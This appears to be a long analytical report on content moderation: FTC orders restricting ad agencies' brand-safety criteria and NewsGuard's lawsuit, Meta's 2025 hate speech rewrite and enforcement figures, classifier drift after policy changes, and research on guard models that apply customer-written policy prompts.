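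The FTC decides which criteria an ad agency can use only on a client's instruction. Its order treats the judgement that a news report is false as a "political or ideological" viewpoint, like the judgement that it is too left-wing. The order exempts "fraudulent content", but fraud could be hard to separate from false reporting. A site that sells a fake cancer cure is probably fraudulent, but one that praises the cure without selling it might count as a news publisher with an unpopular view. An agency would then need a client's instruction to avoid the site because its claims are false.

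### NewsGuard's reply

NewsGuard argues that the FTC is doing what the FTC accuses others of doing. It says Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, thinks its ratings are biased against conservatives and is using competition law to replace NewsGuard's judgement with his own. Crovitz likewise said in MediaPost's *FTC: Dentsu, Publicis, WPP To Discontinue 'Brand Safety' Standards* that the FTC should not be "the arbiter of political bias", and added that NewsGuard did not work with the three agencies. The FTC's complaint quotes messages from 2022 in which Publicis said its clients could use NewsGuard through its exclusion list. Both accounts may be right if the arrangement ended before 2026.

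The FTC had demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025, including its customers' names and its reporters' notes. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages. It says its legal costs were nearly 30% of its revenue from brand-safety services, and that a long-standing client left after the Omnicom order. It also says it has less than 0.1% of the brand-safety market. If so, it is unlikely to have caused any large shift in advertising.

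NewsGuard sued in February 2026, claiming that the FTC had violated its rights to free speech and protection from unreasonable searches. The FTC called the accusations "untethered from both law and fact", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 16 April, the day after the settlements, the agency withdrew its demand for documents and told the court it no longer needed them. The judge then refused to suspend the Omnicom condition while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, according to one of its lawyers in U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. That decision did not settle whether the FTC had acted lawfully.

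NewsGuard appealed, and the appeal appears to be pending. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered. Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, has done better so far. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reports that in October 2025 a divided panel of the same appeals court left in place an order blocking the FTC's investigation of the group.

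### Advertisers' pressure and the regulator's

A single advertiser that avoids a site changes only its own spending, and the site can look for other advertisers. As customers, advertisers gain much more control over the label when they or their agencies act together, because a publisher can't easily replace half the market's buyers. The FTC, which can back its requests with legal powers, has a reasonable case that competition law should prevent rivals from agreeing on which political commentary to fund.

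But its orders also restrict what an agency does alone. If WPP alone decided that its clients should avoid sites with poor records on accuracy, it would still need each client's instruction to act on that decision. This restriction is hard to justify if the orders are meant only to remedy collusion. One defence is that agencies could recreate the common floor without meeting, by all subscribing to the same ratings, and Proskauer notes that the orders prevent coordination through shared lists or vendors. A narrower order could have dealt with that risk by letting each agency choose its own ratings but forbidding agencies to coordinate their choices.

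The FTC objected that the six largest agencies used one standard, but the orders also put all of them under nearly the same restrictions for ten years. One important difference is that clients can opt out of these restrictions by giving an instruction. But an agency that breaks a court order can face contempt proceedings, whereas one that quietly ignored GARM's floor risked little. Ferguson cast the only vote for the FTC's April complaint, because the commission had two members instead of the usual five and the other stood aside, according to Columbia Gorge News.

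Public figures on client instructions would show how much of the old floor reflected what advertisers wanted. Starting in 2027, WPP must report every year how often each publisher appears on lists that clients requested for political reasons. The counts go to the FTC and the monitor, and the order does not require anyone to publish them. Even if they were published, a low count could mean either that few advertisers ever cared about a site's politics or that advertisers would rather not appear in a regulator's statistics.

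## What happens to a classifier when the policy behind it changes?

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and cut back the software that enforced it. Human moderators could learn the new rules from a training document, but a classifier trained on examples labelled under the old policy will keep applying that policy until someone retrains or replaces the classifier.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 posts violate the old rule, and a classifier flags exactly those 200. A new rule allows 80 of those posts and prohibits 20 that the old rule allowed. If the classifier isn't updated, it will wrongly flag 80 posts and miss 20 violations.

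| | Violates the new rule | Does not violate it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (violated the old rule) | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Precision falls overnight from 100% to 60% (120 of 200) and recall falls to 86% (120 of 140), although the posts and the model have not changed.

The quickest response is to raise the threshold, but this is a poor substitute for training the model on the new rule. A higher threshold stops flagging the lowest-scoring posts, which may not be the ones the new rule allows. Suppose the operator raises it until the classifier flags only 140 posts. If the posts the new rule allows score neither higher nor lower than the others, 40% of the flags will still be wrong, and recall will drop to 60% (84 of the 140 posts that still break the rule).

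### Five causes of drift

A rewritten rule is only one reason a label might start to cover different posts. Users may change what they write, for example by inventing a new slur. Annotators may start to read the same rule differently. Engineers may retrain the model, as Jigsaw did with Perspective, sometimes without telling anyone. The operator may also move the threshold, as Meta did in October 2023.

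An operator can separate these causes with a frozen test set if it has stored each item's original label, score and resulting action. It has annotators relabel the items, runs the same items through the current system, and compares the new labels, scores and actions with the stored ones.

| What changed | New labels on old items | Scores on old items | Action on old items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content | Same | Same | Same |
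| The written rule | Different | Same until retraining | Same until retraining |
| The annotators' reading | Different | Same until retraining | Same until retraining |
| The model | Same | Different | Different for some items |
| The threshold | Same | Same | Different for items between the old and new thresholds |

If only the content has changed, the old items will show nothing unusual, but the system will flag a different share of new posts or make more mistakes on them. A new rule and a new reading of the old rule look alike in the table. The operator can tell them apart by asking today's annotators to apply the old wording. If they reproduce the old labels, the new wording caused the difference; otherwise, annotators now read the old wording differently.

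The test is harder to interpret when several things change at once, such as when engineers retrain a model on labels from annotators who have become stricter.

### What Meta rewrote

Meta's new *Hateful Conduct* policy still prohibits direct attacks on people based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. The table compares it with the previous version, which Meta had used since February 2024.

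| Post | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Compares an ethnic group to insects | Banned | Banned |
| Compares women to household objects | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Says that a protected group does not exist | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Says "I hate" a protected group | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Calls gay or transgender people mentally ill | Banned | Explicitly allowed |
| Argues that women should not serve in the military | Banned | Explicitly allowed |
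| Calls immigrants filthy | Banned | Allowed, because the ban moved to another tier |

The last change affects immigrants, whom Meta protects only against the most severe attacks, which it calls Tier 1. The old policy put comparisons to filth in Tier 1, but the new one lists "dirtiness" among the insults in Tier 2, which doesn't cover immigration status. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) quotes training materials under which reviewers should allow a post that calls immigrants filthy but remove one that calls Hispanics dirty.

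A deleted line does not always mean that Meta now allows the speech. The Independent pointed out that the public policy summarises the more detailed rules that moderators follow. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) listed comparisons of Black people to farm equipment among the newly permitted posts, but Meta had moved the ban on them to another paragraph. Meta also named a few things in the new text that the old text had not, such as arguing for a group's incarceration.

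The leaked materials are better evidence of what reviewers were supposed to do, because they mark sample posts "Allow" or "Remove". One of the posts marked "Allow" used a slur about a 17-year-old girl in a photograph. After The Intercept published the example, Meta said it should have illustrated a violation. Any reviewer who followed it would have produced labels that matched neither the old policy nor the one Meta intended.

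### Mistakes, mainstream opinion and political pressure

Meta gave different reasons for loosening its enforcement and loosening its rules. On enforcement, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that automated systems made too many mistakes, and that wrongly removing even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. On the rules, policy chief Joel Kaplan argued that people should be able to say on Facebook what they could say on television or in Congress, according to Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate*.

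EFF, a digital rights group, agreed with the first argument that automated flagging had caused many kinds of mistakes, although it found the new hate speech rules concerning. Those mistakes are a good reason to raise thresholds, but they don't explain why users may now call gay people mentally ill but still may not say this about Catholics. Kaplan's argument does explain the difference, since Meta treats sexuality and gender as subjects of political debate. But religion is also a subject of political debate, so Meta had to choose which groups would lose protection.

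Critics thought Meta had made the changes to please the incoming president. Kate Klonick, a legal scholar, told The Intercept that they amounted to "the open political capture of Facebook". Ben Leiner, a business lecturer quoted in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025), called them a tactic to win favour with the new administration and save money on moderation. Donald Trump said they were "probably" a response to his past threats against Zuckerberg, according to *Calling women ‘household objects’ now permitted on Facebook* (2025).

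Trump had an obvious reason to claim the credit. Zuckerberg gave a milder version of the same story, calling the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. A company might respond to a perceived change in public opinion without any politician asking, and none of these accounts documents a request for particular edits. Still, the choice of topics and the timing fit the critics' explanation well. Meta could have answered some of the suspicion by telling Axios when it wrote the policy and whom it consulted, but it declined to do so.

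### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

Meta changed its enforcement at least as much as the text of its policy. It said its software would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and that it would rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before removing content.

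Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content from Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. That is a 54% fall. Bullying removals also fell, from 7.9 million to 5.1 million, which suggests the new hate rules were not the only cause. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in hate removals came from the new definition and how much from the higher thresholds or the reliance on reports.

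Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. By August, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. These figures measure the number of mistakes, which falls when a company removes less, even if its judgement doesn't improve. If a company makes 1,000 removals and 150 are wrong, cutting removals to 460 at the same error rate reduces the wrong ones to 69.

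Precision is a better guide to Meta's judgement. Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. So Meta's judgement has probably improved, though by less than the 75% might suggest. The definition of a mistake has also changed. Removing a post that called gay people mentally ill was correct in 2024 but would now count as a mistake.

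### Why the prevalence figures can't be compared

For violations that stay up, which precision does not measure, Meta publishes prevalence, the share of all views that were views of violating content. It estimates this share from a labelled sample. Meta told AFP that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

Suppose 200 of every million views are of posts that break the old rule, and the new rule no longer covers 80 of those views but covers 20 others. Measured prevalence drops from 0.020% to 0.014% on the day of the change, although users see the same posts. If weaker enforcement then makes views of every kind of hateful post 43% more common, the count is 200 violating views per million under the new rule, compared with 286 under the old one. The company can truthfully report 0.020%, the same figure as before the change.

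SMEX, a digital rights organisation, made this objection to Meta's first report after the change. It also argued that prevalence would look lower because Meta's systems now detected fewer violations. That point is weaker, because Meta estimates prevalence from labelled samples, not from what its systems remove.

Other things have changed the figure too. In the third quarter of 2025 the prevalence of bullying rose on Facebook, and that of nudity and graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed this largely to better training for reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. The same thing happened to nudity on Instagram in the following quarter, when prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta has attributed other rises in graphic content to its efforts to reduce mistakes and to real-world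 events, and a fall in nudity on Facebook to language models. Together with the rewritten rule, that makes five causes within eighteen months. Meta's method of measuring prevalence is also changing, since it said in March 2026 that AI would begin to help.

Meta could make the hate figures comparable by having the same reviewers label a stored sample from 2024 and a sample from 2025 using both versions of the policy. Comparing the two years under one version would show how the content had changed, and comparing the two versions within one year would show how rewriting the policy had changed the labels.

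The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, did something similar from outside. It collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments on posts by 100 members of Congress, from the six months before and after the change. According to askhoma's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, CCDH used AI to check comments from both periods against Meta's current policies, so a change in the definition can't explain the results. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600.

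Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the classification was about 79% accurate when people checked it. Errors at that rate are unlikely to produce a fourfold rise unless they became much more common in the second period. The number of comments is a bigger concern, because if people wrote twice as many to politicians after Trump took office, threats per comment only doubled. Politics may also have become angrier, and comparing comments to the same politicians on another platform would help separate that from the effect of weaker enforcement.

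CCDH's result is consistent with Meta's statement, which covered hateful conduct across its platforms. Meta handles serious threats under a separate policy, so the rewritten hate rules are unlikely to explain a rise in threats.

### Measuring a new policy before enforcing it

Pinterest measures the effect of a new policy before it changes any classifier. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" of posts that specialists have labelled with particular care. When Pinterest revises a policy, the specialists label the same posts again under the new wording. A diagram of the flow from old labels to new ones then shows which posts no longer break the policy and which now do. In the example at the start of this section, the policy team would see the 80 and the 20 before the change affected any users, and could still reword the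 rule if 80 was more than it had intended.

In the second stage, Pinterest tests its human moderators and its language models against only the new labels, which Tian and colleagues consider enough to reveal whether either has got worse. The old labels are still useful for explaining the errors. In the example, all 100 of the classifier's mistakes match the old rule, so the engineers would know the model was out of date and not simply bad at the task.

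Pinterest also runs two regular checks between policy changes. The first tests its language model on newly added posts, where a drop in performance suggests that content has changed in ways the model can't handle. The second reruns the same model with the same instructions on a fixed version of the golden set, so a different result points to a technical fault.

The golden set deliberately contains many rare and difficult posts, so a policy revision that changes a tenth of the set's labels may change a far smaller share across the whole site. Pinterest would need a random sample to measure that share. The method also treats the specialists' reading of the policy as correct, so it can't show whether the new definition is any good.

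### Changing the precedents instead of the model

Once a company has mapped the difference, it still has to make the classifier follow the new rule. In November 2026, researchers at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, published a way to do this without retraining it. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 50,000 public posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk.

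The researchers simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions, for sad but non-hostile feelings (such as regret over a lost relationship), constructive views, legal education, and factual remarks about one individual. Posts that qualified moved to a lower risk level, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%. The exemptions also contain value judgements. For example, a post that explains divorce law qualifies unless it connects the law to a public controversy.

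CaseLaw labels posts by precedent. One model turns each post into a short structured summary that keeps the riskiest phrases word for word, and another turns the summary into a list of numbers, so that similar posts have similar lists. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 labelled posts, then gives the new post the most common label among those that are similar enough. If none are, a person decides. When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected cases and correct their labels, leaving both models unchanged.

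The table gives the precision and recall of each method, averaged over the four risk levels.

| Method | Precision and recall, old policy | Precision and recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given the policy, with no examples | 49.8%, 49.8% | 45.9%, 46.1% |
| Language model with examples that stay fixed | 64.9%, 64.9% | 54.1%, 53.8% |
| Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | 58.8%, 58.8% | 50.3%, 50.1% |
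| Model fine-tuned on labelled posts | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that also retrieves examples | 79.5%, 78.6% | 66.0%, 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |

The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell about as much as it would if the model still applied the old policy. If it correctly classifies 77% of the posts whose labels stayed the same, and those are 80% of the total, it gets about 62% of all posts right. A few of its old mistakes will also happen to match the new labels, bringing the total close to the 65% that the researchers measured.

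This also makes the comparison somewhat unfair. CaseLaw used thousands of corrected labels, which the fine-tuned model seems not to have had. Retraining that model on the same labels might have closed much of the gap, but with the delay and expense that CaseLaw is designed to avoid. The comparison with Class-RAG is more informative because that method also uses an editable library. It still lost about 13 points, perhaps because its fine-tuned model had learned the old policy and gave the retrieved examples too little weight.

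The simulated change only lowered a post's risk level, so the results don't show how well CaseLaw would handle a rule that bans something new, for which the library might hold few precedents. With 1,000 cases instead of 40,000, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 83.8% to 64.0%. A small platform may not have enough labelled posts for the method to work.

### Categories that widen without a new rule

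Pinterest's specialists and CaseLaw's moderators have to apply a rule the same way for months. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), the psychologist David Levari and colleagues found that people have trouble doing this even with something as simple as colour. Participants saw a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each one was blue. The share of blue dots stayed at half for some participants and gradually fell to 6% for others, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

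The effect persisted even when participants were warned about it or paid to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. The researchers then repeated the experiment with judgements closer to moderation. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject harmless ones.

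Later experiments have reproduced the effect and found its limits. When Sean Devine and colleagues (2022) showed young women a growing proportion of thin bodies, the women began to judge bodies as overweight that they would otherwise have called normal. Wanyi Lyu and colleagues (2021) found the effect with coloured dots, but only when participants didn't learn whether their answers were correct. With feedback, the effect reversed, and people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue as blue dots grew rare. Levari (2022) argued that people were judging each item against the range and frequency of the others they had seen, and showed that the effect could disappear when the mix of items changed in a different way.

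None of these experiments used content moderators, but moderation can create the same conditions. Suppose a platform's classifier gets better at removing obvious abuse before reviewers see it. Reviewers will then see fewer clear violations and may start to mark milder posts as hateful. If engineers train the next model on those labels, it will flag milder posts too, even though the written policy hasn't changed and no customer or government has asked for this. Daily checks by supervisors might cause reviewers to drift in the opposite direction, if they respond to feedback as Lyu's participants did. A platform could detect either drift by slipping a few posts from its frozen test set into each day's queue and checking whether their labels change.

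## Who decides when the customer writes the policy as a prompt?

CaseLaw can apply a new rule without retraining, but moderators still have to find the affected precedents and correct their labels. A policy prompt removes that step too, because the customer writes the rule in ordinary language and the language model receives it with each post.

Engineers train a conventional classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, without giving it the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common.

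Suppose a forum's prompt contains the sentence "Remove posts that attack people for their race, sex or religion", and the owner replaces "religion" with "political party".

| Post | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "Catholics are vermin" | Remove | Allow |
| "Democrats are vermin" | Allow | Remove |
| "Women are vermin" | Remove | Remove |
| "The Pope is wrong about divorce" | Allow | Allow |

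The edit should reverse the first two decisions and leave the others unchanged. A trained classifier would need new labels and another training run to make the same change. If a model with the new prompt still removes the post about Catholics, it isn't following the sentence, however accurate it is on other posts.

Small words in a policy can affect how much an edit changes. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models the guidelines of the social media platform Bluesky, which protect people on grounds "such as" race and religion. If Bluesky deleted "religion", the model would still have to decide whether religion counted, because "such as" introduces examples rather than a complete list.

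### Two models that read a policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, which anyone can download and modify. It takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict. OpenAI had developed the approach for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that it trained by rewarding the model for matching human experts' judgements about what a policy required. The model may have learned the experts' habits of interpretation as well as the skill of applying a policy.

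In OpenAI's hardest test, models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model was right about all of them. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard beat gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's general reasoning model, on this test, but did slightly worse than it on ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot queries. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on all content.

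For its own products, OpenAI runs the reasoning model less often by having small, fast classifiers select the content that model examines. A platform that copied this arrangement could edit its prompt freely, but the prompt would have no effect on posts that the small classifier didn't select. If a forum had just banned attacks on political parties, for example, a first classifier trained on an older definition of hate might never pass such posts to the reasoning model.

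CoPE, from the company Zentropi and researchers at Stanford, is a much smaller model that answers only 0 or 1. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025) wanted it to apply the written policy even where the policy departed from ordinary ideas of hate or harassment. They therefore trained it on the same post twice, once with a strict policy and the label "violates", and once with a lenient policy and the opposite label. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would get one of the two wrong.

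For each of seven subjects, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, they also varied each version slightly, for example by removing one group from the protected list.

This training works only if each policy gives a clear answer, because a vague one lets the model label posts as it would without the policy. To find vague wording, the team had a language model rephrase each policy without changing its meaning. An AI labelling tool built on GPT-4 then labelled the same posts under both wordings. People reviewed the posts whose labels differed, revised the policy, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched closely. Chakrabarti and colleagues call this binocular labelling. If GPT-4 misread both wordings in the same way, the labels matched and nobody reviewed the post at this stage, so GPT-4's own biases about harm could have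 entered the training labels.

The table gives F1 scores from the makers' tests, with OpenAI's older GPT-4o for comparison.

| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

CoPE had not seen the test policies before, but most were variations on policies it had trained on, so the outside dataset is probably a better guide to how it would handle a new customer's rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether CoPE scored low on harassment because the data was inconsistent or because harassment is harder to judge. They tested CoPE only in English and did not check whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

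CoPE's developers also left out policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. The Oversight Board's dispute over the watermelon picture was partly about what people mean by the slogan, and CoPE was not trained to apply a rule that depended on that.

### The same rule in different words

Moving from labelled data to prompts also removes a safeguard. If one annotator misreads a guideline, thousands of other labels dilute the mistake, but a badly phrased sentence in a prompt can affect every decision. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify measured how much the phrasing matters. They asked GPT-4o-mini to sort 2,115 requests for playlists, which moderators at a music platform had labelled, into categories such as hate and self-harm.

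The researchers rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping nearly the same content. The version with bullet points and sections produced the most accurate results, and the wordiest version produced the least accurate. Changing the file format, for example from plain text to JSON, also affected accuracy. Adding facts and examples to the policy helped on average, but the amount varied by category.

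A version of the prompt with altered punctuation and a more concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but they gave different answers to some of the same requests. Prompts with similar average accuracy can disagree often. If two prompts are each wrong on about 210 of 1,000 requests, they could agree on every request or disagree on as many as 420. A manager who compared only the averages might consider the prompts interchangeable, even though choosing one over the other could change the answers many users get.

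Rewording a policy can still change the verdicts of more recent models, though perhaps not the strongest ones. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested models that judge whether an AI agent's actions complied with a safety policy. They reworded the policy in ways that three annotators had certified as equivalent. For some of the four smaller models, certain rewordings changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than running the same prompt again did. For a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning did.

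Palla and colleagues worry that platforms will start to prefer rules that models handle well, and that simple yes-or-no rules will replace ones that need judgement. CoPE creates this pressure because it requires unambiguous policies. Its makers think the requirement may be useful because it forces people to state their criteria.

### Instructions or examples?

A customer can also show a model earlier decisions instead of explaining the rule. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches in September 2026 on 4,000 Bluesky posts. A quarter were random, a quarter already had a Bluesky moderation label, a quarter resembled the labelled posts but had no label, and a quarter came from verified organisations and were probably harmless. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled their disagreements.

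For the first approach, the models received short definitions of each label, sometimes with detailed rules and Bluesky's reasons for moderating. For the second, they received the short definitions and ten earlier decisions per label. Typical examples of each label worked better than randomly chosen examples or examples similar to the post being labeled. The table shows F1 scores on the random posts.

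| Model | Full written policy | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Everything it flagged was a violation, but it found only 12% of the violations. Fewer than 30 of the random posts broke the rules, so one or two posts could reverse the small differences in the table. The gap between Gemini and Bluesky's system is much larger, but it depends on labels from the researchers, none of whom was a professional moderator. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers had to reconstruct part of the policy.

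Instructions have a clearer advantage over examples in speed and price. Adding examples made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and made GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much. Detailed rules also roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. A short definition of "rude" left the rest of the meaning to the models, which applied a stricter standard than the researchers did.

"Rude", "intolerance" and "threat" remained the hardest labels. Most disagreements between the human labellers involved them, and Bluesky leaves them to human moderators while software handles labels such as nudity. When the models worked from examples, "rude" accounted for 43% of their false alarms on random posts.

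One post read, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled it a threat, citing the policy's ban on promoting violence against groups. Another model, Qwen 3.5, labelled it safe, citing the same policy's permission for harsh political opinions. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, two of the researchers agreed only 40% of the time on which decision was better. If a customer's prompt doesn't settle such a case, the label will depend on which model the customer uses.

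### Adopting someone else's list of harms

Many developers install a guard model, which checks the inputs or outputs of another AI system, and keep the list of harms that comes with it instead of writing their own policy. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guard models on sentences from web pages that mention people's gender or origin. It also tested four filters that developers use to remove text before training a language model.

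MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.604. Llama Guard's kappa was only 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. The next table shows the most common reasons for an unsafe label from each guard model, among 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged.

| Guard model | Origin of its list | Most common reasons, as a share of its flags |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta's usage policy | Intellectual property 34.7%, privacy 33.9%, weapons 6.7% |
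| MD-Judge | SALAD-Bench, a research benchmark | Representation and toxicity 75.1%, socioeconomic harms 11.8%, information and safety 9.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba's own list | Crimes that involve no violence 24.0%, sensitive political topics 22.8%, sex 19.7% |

Some of these differences may only be in naming, since two models can flag the same sentence for different reasons. But the low kappa scores show that Llama Guard often flagged different sentences too.

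The filters covered a narrower range of subjects. Two were lists of slurs and sexual words, and two were trained classifiers for toxic or abusive language. None covered privacy violations or copyright infringement. The list of sexual words had the highest agreement with the guard models, with a kappa of about 0.5 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, even though a word list matches words regardless of context.

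Suppose a newspaper uses Qwen3Guard to screen questions to a chatbot about the news. It can then block a reader's question for falling under "Politically sensitive topics", although nobody at the newspaper decided that politics was unsafe. Qwen3Guard also labels some content "controversial" rather than safe or unsafe. Stranisci and colleagues counted this content as unsafe, and a newspaper that did the same would block more questions than one that allowed it. If the newspaper uses Llama Guard instead, it adopts categories that Meta drew up for users of Meta's models.

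Changing suppliers doesn't remove every bias, because all three models share some. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Llama Guard labelled 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people unsafe, compared with 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard labelled 68.3% and 43.6% unsafe, respectively. Llama Guard also flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, but that figure is harder to interpret because 99.3% of those sentences contained a word from the list of sexual terms, so many may have come from pornographic sites.

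Two linguistics students labelled 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models had flagged. This is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also asked the students whether to remove the text, while the guard models classified it as safe or unsafe. Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments suggest that people find fewer violations when they judge whether something breaks a rule than when they only describe it.

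A developer can try to replace the supplied list of harms. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the newer Llama Guard 4's policy with Bluesky's, the model's F1 score on random posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24. Llama 4 Scout, the general model Meta made it from, scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training on Meta's list seems to have made Llama Guard 4 worse at following other lists.

### The prompt or the model's own idea of harm?

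Supporters say policy prompts give the choice of definition back to the customer. Sceptics reply that the model's learned sense of "harm" still determines the result in close cases.

There is good evidence that models respond to the prompt. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

Results are less encouraging when policies require opposite verdicts on the same content. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with images. A photograph of a naked body in a medical setting, for example, might be acceptable under a medical education policy but not under a family one. The main score gives credit only when a model handles the change of policy correctly. Six existing guard models scored between 1.6 and 10.5, and the best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6. The researchers'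 own model scored 72.1 after training on matched pairs of policies, an approach similar to CoPE's.

The models may have failed because they misread the policy, rather than because they applied a learned idea of harm. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tried to exclude prior knowledge by rewriting policies in entirely invented terms. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policies also used invented terms.

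The scoring is strict because a model has to judge every rule in a policy correctly. The policies averaged about 20 rules, so a model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time would get them all right in only about 54% of cases (0.97^20). By the same calculation, a score of 12.9% corresponds to about 90% accuracy per rule. The last drop could mean that GPT-5.5 normally relies on familiar ideas of harm, or that invented vocabulary is hard to follow.

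Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this more directly. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the prompt, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and in 82% when the model reasoned before answering. It changed in only 36% for DynaGuard, a guard model that Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, designed to apply rules written by its users. Changing the order of the rules also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

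When Li and colleagues removed every rule, all the models labeled nearly everything safe, so a fixed idea of harm does not fully explain DynaGuard's result. When some rules remained, DynaGuard may have extended one of them to cover the conversation, or responded to a list of prohibitions regardless of whether any of them applied.

A better experiment would compare cases where the policy agrees with the model's default labels to cases where it conflicts with them. Researchers would first have the model label posts as harmful or not, without giving it a definition of harm. They would then write equally clear policies that ban or allow each kind of post, and have people decide the correct verdicts under those policies.

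| | Policy bans it | Policy allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Model usually calls it harmful | Agreement | Conflict |
| Model usually calls it harmless | Conflict | Agreement |

A model whose only problem is poor reading should make about as many mistakes in all four cells. If a model is right 95% of the time when the customer's rule and its learned sense of harm agree, but only 70% when they conflict, the learned sense is overriding the rule. The researchers should also separate obvious cases from borderline ones, since the sceptics' claim is mainly about borderline cases. When even careful readers of the policy disagree about a post, there is no correct verdict to test against, but researchers could still record which verdict each model tends to give.

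No one has run that experiment yet, but the existing evidence suggests that customers gain substantial control when they write explicit rules and use a strong general model. They gain much less from a small guard model or a prompt that says "remove harmful content", because such a prompt leaves the definition of "harmful" to whoever trained the model.

### Edits that leave no record

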